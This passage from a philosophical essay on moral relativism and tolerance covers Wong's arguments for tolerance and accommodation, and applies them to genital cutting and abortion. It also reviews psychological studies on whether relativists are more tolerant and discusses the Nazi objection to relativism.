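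Bennigson thinks that agent relativism can contribute more than this. In his view, it provides particular grounds for tolerance, and Wong's relativism, which he takes to be appraiser relativism, does not. In the press example, an appraiser relativist in our society can truly call the censorship wrong, so the case for leaving it alone has to rest on the justification principle. An agent relativist has to agree that the officials are acting rightly. Bennigson combines this verdict with principles about interference that people already hold, such as the belief, which many share, that it is wrong to force others to stop doing something that they are right to do. If we accept that principle and agent relativism is true, we should not impose the sanctions.

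Ressler is not sure that Bennigson's argument avoids the problem he sees in Wong's, but with the principle in this example, it does. If two governments merely disagree about censorship, each thinks the other is acting wrongly, so a principle that protects right actions gives neither a reason not to interfere. Agent relativism gives them a reason because it leads each to judge that the other is acting rightly. But an agent relativist then has no moral objection to the other's policy. Bennigson's argument therefore supports only non-interference, while Wong's supports tolerance in the full sense, because people who accept it can still think the censorship is wrong.

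Agent relativism also applies to the government that is considering sanctions. If our code permits sanctions against censors, an agent relativist must say that imposing them is also right. The principle against interfering with right actions helps only if our code includes it and gives it priority. *Moral relativism and tolerance*, Michael Green's 2009 course notes from Pomona College, states the general point. Green assumes that our moral code can justify interference only if the code is correct. If the correct code for us is our society's, relativism gives us no reason to be more or less tolerant than that code already is. If a code is correct only when it is correct for everyone, relativism implies that no code is correct, which removes the moral reasons for interfering but turns relativism into nihilism. Green thinks the anthropologists wanted people to follow their own code at home and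 set it aside when dealing with other societies, and he doubts that they can have both. He leaves open whether a third argument could do better.

Wong's argument is a good candidate. People can accept it without setting their own code aside abroad, because the justification principle is part of that code. Green is right that relativism cannot add a principle to the code, but it can change what an existing principle requires in practice. Suppose a host has a rule never to serve guests anything they are allergic to. If the host learns that a guest is allergic to nuts, the same rule excludes more dishes. Another host, who has no such rule and does not care about allergies, can learn the same fact and leave the menu as it was. Similarly, if relativism is true, fewer of our values can justify interfering with people in other societies, so those of us who accept the justification principle have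 to leave more of what those people do alone. Those who reject the principle also have fewer justifications that others would have reason to accept, but they never thought interference required one.

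## Does pluralistic relativism give every society a reason to accommodate others?

Wong's 1984 argument applies only to people who accept the justification principle. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he argued that more than one morality is true, but that every true morality includes accommodation, the value of keeping non-coercive and constructive relations with people whose serious moral views conflict with one's own. If he is right, a code that gives accommodation no weight is defective even if everyone in the society accepts it.

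### Two moralities in one family

Wong grew up in a Chinese American family in the Midwest, where duties to family weighed more heavily on him than on his European American friends. His mother once told him that she did not understand the American obsession with happiness, because fulfilling one's responsibilities to others mattered most. Wong recalls that half of him agreed with her and the other half wanted to be free to pursue happiness.

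He finds the same conflict in the 1986 film *A Great Wall*, in which a Chinese American family visits relatives in China. The daughter of the Chinese family learns about privacy from her American cousin and then objects when her mother opens her mail. The mother cannot see why she should need permission to find out what is going on in her daughter's life.

Wong would call the mother's morality relationship-centred. Moralities of this kind, which include Confucian ethics and the southern African ethics of Ubuntu, give priority to family and community, and hold that people fully realise themselves only in relationships with others. Autonomy-centred moralities give priority to individual rights, which protect people's freedom to live as they please. The two kinds differ in emphasis. The mother may grant that privacy has some value, and the daughter presumably cares about her mother, but they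 rank the two values differently. The values can also support each other. Wong points out that Americans who felt no care or respect for women, African Americans or Native Americans were willing to deny them equal rights.

Such conflicts can produce what Wong calls moral ambivalence. Someone sees that a person who disagrees with them about a serious moral question is being reasonable, and becomes less sure that their own answer is the only right one. Wong argues that relativism best explains this experience. He admits that disagreement alone proves little, since people may lack evidence or believe what flatters them, as when successful people forget how much help they had. But he doubts that such errors explain every serious disagreement, and they seem especially unlikely to explain one where both sides accept the same values and know the same facts.

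Christopher Gowans, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that moral ambivalence is common. Many people will call an opponent reasonable, but few become less confident in their own view. Gowans suspects that ambivalence is more often a result of accepting Wong's relativism than a reason for accepting it. This would weaken the argument from ambivalence, but Gowans thinks Wong has a better argument, which starts from what moralities do for human beings.

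### What moralities are for

On Wong's account, human cultures developed moralities to promote and regulate cooperation between people, and to bring coherence to each person's motives, which range from selfish to altruistic and often conflict. Wong now calls this second function motivational coherence, while in 2006 he spoke more broadly of individual flourishing. In a review of *Moral Relativism and Chinese Philosophy*, Sullivan summarises Wong's thesis as saying that an adequate morality regulates cooperation and beneficially transforms people's natural propensities.

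Human nature limits which moralities can do this. Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong, in *Naturalizing Ethics*, compare moralities to food, clothing and shelter, since not every kind of these suits an animal like us. Wong derives several constraints:

- **Reciprocity.** Self-interest is deep and persistent, so a morality cannot count on pure altruism. It has to include some norm of returning good for good.
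- **Effective agency.** People must be able to set reasonably clear priorities among their ends and act on them with a fair chance of success.
- **Personal relationships.** People acquire this ability largely through those who care for them early in life, so a morality has to foster families or something like them. It must also let people favour those close to them to some extent.

Wong rejects simple cultural relativism because a society can accept a code that violates the constraints. He can therefore also criticise atrocities that a society approves of.

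But many different moral codes satisfy the constraints. Parents who read their children's letters and parents who knock before entering a child's room can both raise adults who return favours, make plans and love their families. Wong adds what he calls local criteria for choosing between such codes. These are the value priorities that distinguish one group's morality from another's. A group member's moral statement is true if it follows from the group's norms and those norms satisfy the universal constraints. Wong leaves most of this choice to groups because cooperation would break down if each individual chose separately.

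How much variety this allows is partly an empirical question. The philosopher David Copp has a similar theory, in which the correct code for a society is the one it would be rational for that society to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copp thinks all societies have the same basic needs and that these matter far more than their other values, so he expects justified codes to be much alike. Wong expects them to differ more.

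A universalist can accept all these facts about human nature and still deny that there is more than one true morality. A single morality might require parents to guide their children and permit different ways of doing so, with or without opening the mail. Wong answers that groups differ in their value priorities as well as their circumstances. But a universalist could say that the one true morality lets each group set its own priorities, within limits. The two views would then recommend nearly the same conduct and differ mainly over whether to call the result one morality or several.

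Gowans raises a harder problem about which group's norms determine what is true for a person. Suppose a few Confucian families live in the largely individualistic United States and think that American society has the wrong priorities. If American norms determine what is true for them, they are mistaken simply because they are outnumbered. Wong can reply that they also belong to the Confucian tradition and are right by its norms. But many people belong to several groups with conflicting norms, and Gowans thinks Wong has not explained which norms then count. If the answer depends on each person's mix of loyalties, the theory comes close to making morality relative to individuals. Gowans adds that a group's norms surely do not become true when they result from coercion or oppression.

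### From permanent disagreement to accommodation

The argument for accommodation can be set out in five steps:

1. Some serious moral disagreements will never go away, because the universal constraints do not rank the values at stake.
2. People on opposite sides of these disagreements still have to live and work together.
3. An adequate morality must promote cooperation among them.
4. They could not cooperate for long if they treated every serious disagreement as a reason to use force or break off relations.
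5. So any adequate morality gives some weight to non-coercive and constructive relations with moral opponents.

Step 4 is an empirical claim and only partly true. Many states have kept order for centuries while forbidding minority religions, and their subjects went on trading, farming and paying taxes together. Wong could reply that those states secured cooperation but sacrificed morality's other function, since people who must hide their deepest convictions are unlikely to flourish. That is a fair reply, but the argument then depends on how much flourishing an adequate morality has to provide, and for whom.

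Accommodation requires more than tolerance. In the earlier example of a government that restricts its press, a tolerant foreign government would disapprove of the censorship but impose no sanctions, and could then have nothing more to do with the censors. *Coping with Moral Difference* (2006), the last chapter of *Natural Moralities*, recommends staying on constructive terms with opponents, remaining open to compromise and working with them on other issues. It also recommends that people focus on the parts of their own moral projects that are more likely to win agreement. A government that followed this advice might cooperate with the censors on public health while continuing to argue with them about journalists, or raise the case of a jailed editor before challenging the whole press law.

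Wong also wants people to learn from their opponents. Philosophers who write about disagreement often discuss two friends who split a restaurant bill, work out the tip in their heads and get different answers. If the friends are equally good at arithmetic, each may have as much reason to doubt their own answer as to trust it. Wong thinks serious moral disagreements are different, because we seldom know enough about the other side's values to tell whether they have judged as well as we have. He concludes that we should try to find out, though we may have to act on our own values in the meantime. He adds that the inquiry might end up supporting universalism.

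People may change their commitments because of what they learn. Following the ancient Daoist text *Zhuangzi*, Wong suggests that we try to make our morality more inclusive by taking in what we appreciate in others. The daughter in the film might still believe in privacy but also come to see her mother's curiosity as a form of care.

### Why letting others be is not enough

Accommodation is one value among several, so others can outweigh it. In the 1991 essay *Relativism*, Wong rejected the idea that relativists must simply leave people alone. Relativists still hold moral values, and they may call a practice monstrous even if they think no neutral argument would condemn it. Their reluctance to impose their values is itself one of those values, and they have to weigh it against the others without a general rule for doing so. Wong thought they might rightly decide to stop a practice that involved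 human sacrifice.

His 2023 book returns to the point, applying accommodation to female genital cutting and abortion. Leaving people alone settles neither case, because the disagreement is partly about someone else, a child or a foetus. Leaving the choice to the parents or the pregnant woman is itself a decision, as it was for Harrison's doctor.

### Female genital cutting

The term covers very different procedures. The mildest is a nick to a girl's vulva that leaves no lasting change. The most severe, infibulation, removes the external genitalia and narrows the vaginal opening. Some writers treat the whole range as a counterexample to relativism. They argue, as Earp reports in *Between Moral Relativism and Moral Hypocrisy* (2016), that all of these practices are wrong in every culture because they are so harmful and so oppressive to women. Others accuse these writers of cultural bias and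 a double standard.

A pluralistic relativist can reject some forms of genital cutting. If infibulation does lasting damage to women's health and wellbeing, a morality that demands it may fail to promote their flourishing, which would make that morality inadequate whatever the society thinks. Critics of the nick cannot rely on the same evidence of physical damage.

An American prosecution made the milder end of the range a public issue. In 2017 the authorities arrested Jumana Nagarwala, a doctor from the Dawoodi Bohra, a small Shia Muslim community with roots in South and Southeast Asia. As Buckler (2024) relates, she and other members of the community protested that they practised a minimally invasive "nick" and not mutilation. Nagarwala was the first person charged under a 1996 federal law. *Medically Unnecessary Genital Cutting and the Rights of the Child* explains that the law made an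 exception for medical necessity but none for "custom or ritual". (A federal judge struck the law down in 2018 on the ground that Congress had no power to pass it, which left the moral question open.)

The anthropologist Richard Shweder, who had already written about genital cutting for the *Daedalus* issue *The End of Tolerance* (2000), sided with the Dawoodi Bohra, who circumcise both boys and girls. American law allows parents to have a boy circumcised for religious reasons, and Shweder argued that the Bohra procedure for girls is less invasive than male circumcision. He therefore thought fairness required the law to permit both.

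The ethicist Brian Earp agrees that the law is inconsistent. In *Why was the U.S. ban on female genital mutilation ruled unconstitutional* (2020), he points out that it forbids some procedures on girls that are less severe than permitted operations on boys and on intersex children, whose sex characteristics do not fit the usual definitions of male and female. But in *Against legalising female ‘circumcision’ of minors* (2022), a reply to Shweder, he opposes removing the inconsistency by permitting more cutting. In his view, all children have a strong interest in deciding for themselves, when they are old enough, whether to have their genitals cut without a medical need.

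Neither Shweder nor Earp needs relativism to make his case. Shweder appeals to equal treatment and Earp to the rights of the child, and most Americans already accept both principles. Their disagreement resembles the one between the mother and daughter in the film, since it concerns how far a family and a religious community may shape a child before the child can choose. This supports Wong's claim that moral conflicts between cultures often recur within a single culture.

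Wong puts the factual question first, under the heading "What Is Female Genital Cutting?", which fits his view that we owe other people's traditions a serious inquiry before we judge them. He thinks stereotypes of other peoples as savage have long helped to excuse their exploitation. Inquiry may also reveal room for compromise. In 1996, doctors at a Seattle hospital considered offering Somali families a small cut to the clitoral hood that removed no tissue, partly because some parents said they would otherwise have their daughters cut elsewhere. Li's *Tolerating the Intolerable* describes the plan as one for a medically safe clitoridectomy and reports that the hospital abandoned it because of public outrage.

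In the Seattle plan, the doctors tried to accommodate parents whose practice they disliked. They listened to them and looked for something that both sides could accept and that might prevent a worse injury. But the compromise was mainly between doctors and parents, and the girls would have undergone the procedure. Earp thinks the most important question is whether the girl herself can consent, and good relations between the adults do not answer it. A commitment to accommodation can guide how opponents treat each other, but they need some other value to decide how much they may concede at a third party's expense.

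In December 2025 the philosopher Kathleen Stock criticised a *Journal of Medical Ethics* article on genital cutting as cultural relativism. Why Evolution Is True's *Kathleen Stock on female genital mutilation* (2025) agreed with her and defined cultural relativism as the view that people can make moral comparisons within a culture but not between cultures. Wong does not hold that view, since he thinks some cultures' moralities are inadequate and that people may judge the rest by their own values.

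### Abortion

Abortion divides people who share a legal system, so each side lives under laws that the other helps to make. In his 1991 essay, Wong described a split among people who believe that abortion wrongly takes a life. Some want to prohibit it, while others oppose prohibition because they admit that reasonable people disagree about the moral status of the foetus and that reason seems unable to settle the question. The first group thinks the second does not take life seriously enough, and the second thinks the first ignores how deep the disagreement goes. Wong saw some force in each position and did not claim that relativism could decide between them.

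Accommodation affects how opponents of abortion and defenders of abortion rights should act, though it does not decide between them either. They can work together where they agree, such as on support for poor mothers, and each side can find out what the other actually believes. Wong's 2023 discussion includes sections on undermining stereotypes of the other side and on encounters between people with different moral views, and cites several works on the Citizens' Assembly that Ireland convened in 2016. Its 99 members, selected to reflect the population, spent several weekends listening to experts, campaigners and one another. Most of them voted to liberalise one of Europe's strictest abortion laws, and in a 2018 referendum about two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

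The Irish case shows that people can discuss abortion at length without treating each other as enemies. It is weaker evidence that accommodation leads to compromise, because one side won the referendum decisively. A voter who believed that abortion kills a child had reason both to be glad the debate was civil and to think the result was terrible. Wong suggests in *Coping with Moral Difference* that voting can work like a Confucian ritual, a shared practice that expresses respect between people who remain opposed. Losing voters might accept this and still campaign to reverse the decision, which accommodation allows.

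### How much of the argument is relativist?

Wong holds that every adequate morality must include accommodation, so he avoids the objection that tolerance is not a duty in societies like the Hills. But Gowans points out that this requirement comes from the claim that all moralities serve to promote cooperation, which is the part of Wong's theory that is not relativist. Strictly speaking, then, Wong's argument for accommodation is not an argument from relativism.

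Wong's relativism still supports step 1, the claim that some disagreements are permanent. But universalists can accept this claim too, if they think bias and ignorance will always keep some people from finding the right answer. If they also agree that morality has to sustain cooperation, they have nearly the same reason for accommodation as Wong does.

Relativism makes more difference to the spirit in which people compromise. Universalists who are sure they are right will see a compromise as a concession to error, which they may have to make for the sake of peace. Pluralistic relativists can think that their opponents' morality is as well justified as their own, so compromising need not mean accepting something false. They also have more reason to expect to learn something.

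### Are the constraints too thin, or too liberal?

Some critics may think that Wong's constraints exclude too little. A harsh hierarchy can satisfy a norm of reciprocity if masters protect servants in return for obedience, and the servants may love their families and plan their days sensibly. Wong can answer that he never meant the universal constraints to be the only basis for criticism. We can also judge the hierarchy by our own local criteria, though its rulers may reply that they have local criteria too.

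Other critics may suspect that effective agency and accommodation are just liberal values renamed. This suspicion is weaker for agency, because a Confucian son who arranges his whole life around his parents' needs can have clear priorities and act on them well. Wong is also quite critical of liberalism. He faults John Rawls, the leading liberal philosopher of the last century, for failing to account for the importance of community and family, and argues that liberal morality itself must value community to produce capable individuals.

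Wong draws heavily on Chinese sources when he discusses accommodation. In *The Moral Beauty of Harmony in Music, Soup, Society, and State*, Wong (2025) argues that early Confucian thinkers left room for disagreement and contest in their ideal of harmony, which they explained with metaphors from music and cooking. A soup needs different ingredients, and nobody would want one made by adding water to water. This is good evidence that people can value accommodation without being liberals, but it does not show that every adequate morality must value it, since Confucians and liberals might just happen to share this value.

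Gowans finds a different bias in the constraints, towards a scientific picture of human nature. Wong requires reciprocity because he thinks self-interest is too deep to remove, but Mahayana Buddhists believe that everyone can overcome it completely through meditation and moral discipline, and live for the sake of all beings. Wong allows that other approaches may be legitimate, but if the Buddhist view is one of them, it is unclear why everyone should accept his list of constraints.

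### Cooperation at home and coercion abroad

The most serious difficulty is that if the function of morality is to promote cooperation within a group, that function gives the group no reason to be gentle with outsiders. The Crimean Tatars, who raided their neighbours for slaves every year, presumably cooperated well enough with one another. Flanagan and his co-authors, including Wong, describe morality as having developed among people living in "mutually dependent communities", but the Tatars depended on their Russian neighbours mainly for captives.

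Wong states the value of accommodation more broadly, as peaceful coexistence between people with rival moral conceptions, and his theory offers two ways to defend this extension. First, societies now depend on each other for trade, security and much else, so a morality must now also support cooperation across borders. Second, groups overlap. The Confucian families in Gowans's example are both Americans and members of a tradition centred elsewhere, and a society that teaches its members to coerce foreigners with different values may find it hard to stop them from coercing such neighbours too.

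Both replies work best for societies that are roughly equal in power or closely mixed, and worst for a strong society facing a weak one, as with the colonised peoples whom Herskovits wanted to protect in 1947. European powers could take much of what they wanted by force, and for long periods doing so did little obvious harm to cooperation at home.

Wong has another argument for powerful societies, which he does not present as universal. He addresses it to readers whose societies have benefited from exploiting others and whose own moral traditions now recognise that this was wrong. He argues that these readers should study the traditions their predecessors dismissed as barbaric, because careless dismissal is disrespectful and may repeat the old excuses. Because the argument appeals to values these readers already hold, it would give a powerful society that did not regret its conquests no reason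 to change. If that society could also seize everything it needed from its neighbours, the argument from cooperation would give it little reason to accommodate them either.

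## Are people who accept relativism more tolerant?

A powerful society that accepted relativism might be gentle with its neighbours even if it had no good reason to be, because beliefs often change people's behaviour in ways that do not follow logically from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jesse Prinz, who ties moral truth to the sentiments of the person judging, claims that relativism provides no reason for tolerance, but that accepting it makes people more tolerant, and that this counts in its favour. Greater tolerance would be a reason to welcome the spread of relativism, but not evidence that relativism is true.

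Whether Prinz is right is a question for psychologists. They have mostly studied whether relativists are more tolerant than objectivists, which is easier to find out than whether relativism makes people more tolerant.

### Measuring relativism and tolerance

In the usual test of relativism, researchers describe two people who disagree about a moral issue and ask participants whether both can be right. Participants who answer that at least one must be mistaken count as objectivists. Wright and Pölzler (2021), in *Should morality be abolished?*, use a more detailed version. They ask first about two people from the same culture, and then about two people from different cultures, each of whom agrees with the majority in their own culture. Participants who think only one person is right in the first case but both are right in the second count as cultural relativists. Those who think both are right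 even within one culture count as subjectivists. Many other studies put all non-objectivists into one group, which may include people who think moral claims are neither true nor false.

The test can also misclassify agent relativists. If a Greek and a Callatian disagree about a Callatian funeral, an agent relativist says that only the Callatian is right, and the usual scoring counts that answer as objectivist.

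Participants may not understand the question as philosophers do. In Wright and Pölzler's first study, 40% of the answers about the chemical formula of water were not objectivist. The figure fell to 10% when the researchers simplified the wording for a second study, but it was 48% in another version of that study, which began with two people who agree. The share of objectivist answers about selling children on the internet was 62% in the first study, and 81% and 51% in the two versions of the second. People's views about water and the sale of children can hardly vary this much, so some of the variation must come from the wording.

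To measure tolerance, psychologists ask how people would treat someone who disagrees with them or does something they may object to, such as whether they would be friends with the person, shun them or support a law against the behaviour. These questions are fairly close to what philosophers mean by tolerance. But Wright and Pölzler's questionnaire also treats willingness to speak publicly for the behaviour as a sign of tolerance, and against it as a sign of intolerance. Someone who argues against a practice but otherwise leaves people alone is a model of tolerance, while someone who campaigns for it has nothing to tolerate. A person who does not care about an issue can therefore score as more tolerant than a person who cares and shows restraint.

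### What the surveys found

In *The Perceived Objectivity of Ethical Beliefs*, Goodwin and Darley (2009) report that objectivists were less comfortable with the idea of sharing a room with someone who disagreed with them about an ethical issue, more likely to say that the other was "not a moral person", and less able to imagine giving up their own belief. These differences remained after controlling for how strongly people agreed with the belief, and a follow-up study with slightly different measures found them again. The two psychologists reported the same association in 2012, in *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others*. Some philosophers have expected objectivists to be the better listeners, because if there is a fact to discover, an opponent may have noticed something you missed, whereas if morality is only a matter of preference, there is little to learn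 from arguing.

Objectivists also explained disagreement differently. Asked why someone might think it acceptable to rob to pay for a holiday, one objectivist said the person "obviously has no values". A participant who saw morality as more subjective suggested the person might be a hedonist. Goodwin and Darley suspected that objectivists were less inclined to think of alternatives, and tested this with a logic puzzle that has no moral content. People who solved it tended to be less objectivist about ethics, with a correlation of 0.36 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A habit of considering alternatives might therefore make people both less objectivist and more tolerant, without either causing the other.

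Jennifer Wright and her colleagues had also found, in studies published in 2008 and 2014, that people were less tolerant about issues they regarded as objective. Because critics had questioned how such studies measured objectivism, Wright and Pölzler tested the link again with their new questions. They wanted to know whether moral judgment itself makes people intolerant, as some philosophers who want to abolish morality claim. In their first study, 159 online participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk sorted issues into moral, social, personal and factual ones. They were much less tolerant about moral issues on which they were objectivists than about other moral issues. Among participants who had issues of both kinds, the average gap was large, between 0.9 and 1 times the standard deviation of the gap across individuals. Participants were about as tolerant on moral issues where they were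 not objectivists as on matters of social convention.

But some of the large gap must reflect differences in how bad people thought the acts were. Most participants were objectivists about selling children, while only 18% were objectivists about helping terminally ill patients to die. Nearly everyone would want a law against selling children, whatever they thought about the nature of moral truth, and few would call that intolerant.

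In *Relativism or tolerance?* (2019), Collier-Spruel, Hawkins and colleagues avoided this difficulty by treating relativism and tolerance as general traits of a person. They developed a separate questionnaire for each trait and gave both, along with measures of 40 other characteristics, to more than 3,200 participants across nine samples. The two traits overlapped but were associated with different characteristics. Relativists tended to be politically liberal, to value moral principles less and to act on them less. Tolerant people were only slightly more liberal than others and scored higher on a broad range of moral values, both liberal and conservative. This makes sense if tolerance requires disapproval, since people need moral values of their own to disapprove of anything.

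Lauren Collier-Spruel and Mike Furr, two of the researchers, report in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) that 71% of the people who scored low on relativism scored high on tolerance. Objectivism is therefore compatible with tolerance, at least as people describe themselves. The share among relativists may be higher still, so the figure does not show that objectivists are equally tolerant. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, describe relativism and tolerance as highly correlated.

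### Conviction and humility

Wright and Pölzler also looked for other factors that might explain the link. In their statistical model, people who believe their community agrees with them are more likely to be objectivists, objectivists hold their moral views with more conviction, and people with more conviction are less tolerant. In the first study, people one standard deviation higher in conviction were 0.58 standard deviations higher in intolerance, with the other factors in the model held constant. The figure for objectivism was only 0.12, which could easily have been chance. In the second study, with 251 participants, the figures were 0.49 for conviction and 0.23 for objectivism, and the objectivism figure was too large to put down to chance. The direct link between objectivism and intolerance is therefore modest at most, and much weaker than the link with conviction.

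This need not count against Prinz. If objectivism strengthens people's convictions, becoming a relativist might make someone more tolerant by weakening their convictions. But the researchers chose the order of the steps in the model, and surveys taken at a single point in time cannot confirm that order. People may just as well start with a strong conviction and conclude that it is objectively true.

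Even if relativism comes first, weakening people's convictions is an odd way to make them tolerant. A Greek who becomes a relativist and then stops minding how the Callatiae treat their dead will leave them alone out of indifference rather than tolerance.

Humility may be a better way to become tolerant, and objectivists can have it too, because someone can believe that a moral question has one right answer and still doubt that they have found it. In a third study, with 100 participants, Wright and Pölzler added a questionnaire about humility, which they understand as recognising that one may be wrong and being open to other views. Humbler people were less intolerant (the correlation was −0.32), even about issues on which they were objectivists. They also tended to be less objectivist and to have weaker convictions, but humility still predicted tolerance after the researchers controlled for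 both.

### Cheating and giving

Critics of relativism worry that it makes people less moral, whether or not it makes them more tolerant. In 2013 the psychologists Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak reported that people who had read a relativist argument for tolerating female genital mutilation were more likely to cheat in a raffle than people who had read an absolutist argument against it. But the two texts differed in more than their view of moral truth. One argued for tolerating a serious injury to girls and the other condemned it, so reading any argument for leniency, relativist or not, might have loosened people's standards.

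In *Moral realism as moral motivation*, Young and Durwin (2012) used shorter, more neutral prompts. Durwin collected for a children's charity near subway stations in Boston, where 138 people stopped to talk. He asked some whether they agreed that some things are just right or wrong wherever you come from. He asked others whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that moral questions have no absolute right answers. The rest heard neither question. People who heard the objectivist question were twice as likely to donate as those in either other group.

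In the second experiment, 191 people said online how much they would give, up to $20, to a charity of their choice. They offered an average of $9.86 after the objectivist question, $7.32 after a question suggesting that people must discover their own moral truths, and $6.17 after a question about online research. The difference between the averages for the two moral questions was fairly small, at about a third of a standard deviation, and nobody had to pay what they offered.

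People did not give less after the relativist question than after no moral question in either experiment. The results are therefore evidence that thinking about objective morality encourages generosity, but they do not support the fear that relativism reduces it. All but one of the people in Boston agreed with whichever question they heard, so the questions probably reminded them of something they already half believed. Durwin knew what he hoped to find, but he and Young say that canvassers who did not know this found the same pattern. Many other experiments in which a brief prompt seemed to change behaviour have failed to replicate with larger samples, so the doubled donation rate also needs to be tested with a larger sample.

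More recent evidence that relativism does harm depends on what "relativism" means. In *Moral relativists resist health mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, relativism predicted failure to follow health rules among 303 people, even after the researchers controlled for politics and race. The study draws on ethics position theory, which classifies people by their attitudes to moral rules and to harm. Mudrack and Mason explain in *A relativistic approach to moral judgment in individuals* that relativists, in this theory, think universal moral rules should not always be applied unwaveringly. Someone who believes it is objectively right to lie to save a life could count as a relativist under this definition. The study may therefore have found only that people who allow exceptions to moral rules also allow themselves exceptions to health rules.

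Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes studies in which people who had visited more countries were more willing to break moral rules, perhaps because encountering many moral codes had made them slightly relativist. The effects were fairly small. Scientific American's *Is Moral Relativism Really a Problem?* argues that warnings about relativism have mostly been speculation about how relativists would behave, and that the findings so far give little reason for concern. That seems fair, though the same caution applies to Prinz's more hopeful claim.

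### Does relativism cause tolerance, or tolerance relativism?

Some experiments suggest that tolerance influences people's views of morality, rather than the reverse. In *Intergroup tolerance leads to subjective morality*, Yilmaz and colleagues (2020) found that people in Turkey and the United States who were more tolerant of other groups were more likely to see morality as subjective. When they then manipulated tolerance in an experiment, participants' views of morality became more subjective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites work by Rose and Nichols (2019) in which the desire to punish led people towards objectivism. Someone who wants to punish an offender may find it convenient to think that the offence is wrong for everybody.

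Moss and colleagues suggest that tolerant people might talk like relativists because saying that both sides of a moral disagreement can be right partly signals that they will put up with disagreement. In their first study, 210 Americans read an answer that a man called John had supposedly given to the usual test question. Participants who read a relativist answer rated John as more tolerant and more empathic, and as a better person to have as a neighbour or friend, than those who read an objectivist one. In a second study, participants also thought objectivists took morality more seriously. When the researchers asked people to answer in the way that would most impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them, their answers changed accordingly. But simply telling participants that such a person would evaluate them made no difference, so it is less clear that people adopt relativist views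 to make a good impression.

If this theory is right, the usual test of relativism partly measures tolerance, so the two would correlate even if relativism had no effect on behaviour. To test Prinz's claim directly, psychologists would have to change what people believe about moral truth and then see whether those people interfere less with something they still think is wrong. None of these experiments did that. Rai and Holyoak, like Young and Durwin, changed what people read or heard about morality but then measured cheating and giving, while Yilmaz and colleagues changed people's tolerance and measured their view of morality.

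Moss and colleagues also point out that a relativist remark can prevent a quarrel by ending the discussion, much as people stop arguing about food by saying it is a matter of taste. This falls short of Wong's accommodation, which requires people to stay in the conversation and learn from their opponents.

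## Can a relativist condemn an atrocity that a society accepts?

In 1932, Westermarck expressed the hope that people who learned that morality has no absolute standard might become both more tolerant and more critical in their judgments. The British philosopher W. T. Stace answered that this was the wrong kind of tolerance. In a passage that Ressler quotes, he said that people who think one moral standard is as good as another will tolerate widow-burning, human sacrifice, slavery, torture and anything else that some moral code has approved.

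William Swabey defended Westermarck in 1942 by saying that Westermarck wanted people to keep only the moral judgments that express what they really feel. This is probably a fair reading, but a sincere fanatic's judgments would pass this test. Stace wrote before the Holocaust, which has since become the standard example, and some philosophers now call his objection the *argumentum ad Nazium*.

### The objection as an argument

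Stace's own reasoning, in *The Concept of Morals* (1937), was that if whatever a social group thinks good is good for that group, then any moral code is as good as any other, and there is no difference between good and evil. This depends on the phrase "as good as", which Harrison later showed to be ambiguous. The modern objection, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists under the heading "Relativism Implies that Obvious Moral Wrongs are Acceptable", does not need to compare whole codes. It can start from a single act:

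1. If relativism is true, an act is wrong only if the code of the agent's society forbids it.
2. The code of Nazi Germany did not forbid the murder of the Jews.
3. So if relativism is true, the murder of the Jews was not wrong.
4. The murder of the Jews was wrong.
5. So relativism is false.

The argument is valid, so a relativist has to reject premise 1, 2 or 4. Agent relativists hold premise 1 as part of their theory, so they have to reject premise 2 or 4. Appraiser relativists can reject premise 1, because they do not think the agent's code determines whether an act is wrong.

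### The perpetrators' code

For an agent relativist, whether the genocide was wrong depends on the code of the people who carried it out. The relativist's best hope of condemning it is to deny premise 2. The regime hid the killing behind euphemisms and never repealed the law against murder, and most Germans had grown up with a morality that forbade killing innocent people. Fricker (2013) argues in *Styles of Moral Relativism* that a society's moral culture is more than the ideology in power, and Germany's still included the ideas that victims and dissenters used to condemn the Nazis. An agent relativist can therefore say that the killers broke their own society's code.

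But then the wrongness of the genocide depends on how far the Nazis had changed German morality. Suppose they had stayed in power for a century and raised generations who all approved of the killing. An agent relativist would have to say that the later murders were not wrong. Kagan (2023) explains in *Answering Moral Skepticism* that if each code applies only to the members of its own society, and they ought to follow it, individuals can misapply the code but its basic principles cannot be mistaken.

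Under agent relativism, the victims' moral code does not count either, because the victims were not the agents. Most of the Jews whom the Nazis murdered were not German. They lived in Poland, the Soviet Union and other countries that Germany occupied or controlled, and their moral codes forbade the killing.

An agent relativist could instead reject premise 4 and explain that "not wrong" means only that German standards did not forbid the killing. But on this theory there is no other kind of wrongness, so the relativist has no grounds to condemn the killers.

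### Our own code

Appraiser relativists can condemn the Nazi genocide as strongly as anyone else, because they judge it by their own standards. Our standards forbid genocide, so "The Nazi genocide was wrong" is true when we say it, and would be even if every German had approved.

But a committed Nazi who says "The genocide was right" also speaks truly, relative to Nazi standards. Velleman compares such pairs of statements to directions given to two pedestrians walking opposite ways. One is told "straight ahead" and the other "straight back", and both directions are correct.

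Calling approval of genocide "true relative to Nazi standards" concedes little to the Nazi if it means only that those standards permitted genocide, as historians agree they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a claim about what is right for people under a certain code looks like a description, which anyone can accept whatever their own code is. But relativists usually add that no code is privileged over the others. They must then say that neither the facts nor reason need favour our condemnation over the Nazi's approval, which their critics cannot accept.

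Suikkanen, in *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism*, describes the related objection that if wrongness depends on our attitudes, boiling babies alive would not be wrong for us if we had no negative attitude to it. Appraiser relativists can reply that even when we imagine people who approve of such things, we judge them by our actual standards, which forbid it. But they must admit that the imagined people would be speaking truly when they approved. Some relativists appeal instead to the attitudes people would have if they were better informed and more imaginative. This would rule out much of what the Nazis believed, but relativists cannot guarantee that it would rule out all of it.

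Relativists face a trade-off between tolerance and condemnation. Bennigson's argument for non-interference, which relies on agent relativism, implies that no one may interfere with people who act rightly by their own society's code. If the German code had required the genocide, the argument would imply that no one was allowed to stop it. Appraiser relativism lets us condemn the genocide, but we keep our usual reasons to interfere in other societies unless we add a principle such as Wong's.

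### Are we surer of the atrocity than of relativism?

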